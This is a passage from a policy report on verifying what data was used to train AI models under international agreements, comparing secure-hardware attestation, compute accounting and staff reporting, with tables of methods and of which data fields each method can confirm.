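Secure hardware is faster. The processor runs an approved program in a protected part of its memory, then signs an attestation stating which program ran, on what data and with what result. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, did this with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 chip. They calculated statistics for BookCorpus, a collection of novels, in 339 minutes, and the attestation added only a few seconds when the data fitted in protected memory. When the data stayed on disk, the system had to fingerprint each record as it read it, and the job took 577 minutes instead of 332. Developers can also link attestations so that officials can follow a dataset through cleaning and training to the finished model.

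| Method | Largest model tested | What it confirms about data |
|---|---|---|
| Signed record of updates | 2.02 billion parameters, pretraining | Which data each update used |
| Secure hardware | 124 million parameters, pretraining; 8 billion, fine-tuning | Dataset statistics, and which dataset the run used |
| Zero-knowledge proof about a finished model | 13 billion parameters | Nothing |

At 20 tokens per parameter, a run at MIRI's 10²⁴ FLOP limit would train a model about 45 times as large as the biggest one in these pretraining tests.

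An attested figure is also only as accurate as the program that calculated it. If a classifier misses half of the virology papers, the hardware will still sign a figure that is half the true one, so officials would have to approve the classifier first. A fingerprint also doesn't show where a file came from. Chantasantitam and colleagues also exclude physical attacks on the chips, which a government with the chips in its own data centre could attempt.

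### Why verification plans start with compute

Studies of how to verify AI agreements focus much more on chips than on data. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) examine three goals, none of which concerns training data: locating chips, confirming that nobody is using them for a large training run, and verifying that tests of a model are genuine. They conclude that most of the mechanisms need years of research, although physical inspections can often substitute for them.

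*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers rules about data but starts with compute. Verifiers would first account for when and how a country's known AI chips were used, and search for hidden ones. They would then confirm what each declared run did, which would identify its data for testing.

Compute is also hard to measure. Baker and colleagues note that a chip may use anywhere from less than 1% to about 90% of its capacity, so an electricity meter can't directly show how many operations the chip performed. But officials can check a company's declared runs against the total hours its chips were active. If the chips were active for 1 million hours and the declared runs account for 950,000, then 50,000 hours are missing. Text has no comparable total, because nobody can meter how much of it a company has.

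Small gaps in the accounts matter much more for data than for compute. Training on the *s1* examples took only about 7 chip-hours, so 50,000 unaccounted-for chip-hours could hide thousands of such runs. Baker and colleagues accordingly think their methods could verify a rule about 90% of a model's training data, but not necessarily a rule about all of it. Officials could therefore hope to verify the mix of domains in a corpus. It is much harder to verify that a corpus contains no weapons-related biology, because a very small exception would make that claim false.

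Employees may be able to fill some of the gaps. An engineer who added virology exercises late in a run would know about it even if the record didn't show it. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews relatively simple to set up, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government. They suggest having employees regularly visit an office that the verifier controls, so that their employer can't tell who reported something.

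### Field by field

The table assumes that inspectors can access the data on site, as in MIRI's draft, and that the developer kept records during the run.

| Field | From the model or tokenizer | From the records | From the data itself | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source categories | Rough signs of books or code | Whether the run used the declared files | Matches with public datasets and vendors' records | Where unlabelled private text came from |
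| Domain mix | Languages and code, if the tokenizer's data resembles the model's | How often the run used each dataset | Shares of each domain, by sampling | Whether an undeclared dataset too small for the checks changed the mix |
| Synthetic share | No dependable method | Logs from the generating models | The size of files labelled as synthetic | AI-written text that nobody labelled |
| Hazardous-content filtering | Scores on tests of dangerous knowledge | Whether particular known documents were in the run | The filter's error rates on documents the developer hasn't seen | That no dangerous document remains |
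| Reinforcement learning | Success rates on secret tasks | Saved attempts and scores | The tasks and graders | What the model will write, before the run starts |
| Size of the run | Number of parameters | Tokens processed and compute used | Number of distinct tokens | Extra training too small to show in the compute accounts |
| Reasons for using the data | Nothing | Notes and small-scale tests from the time of the decision | Whether the content fits the stated reason | Motives that nobody wrote down or will discuss |
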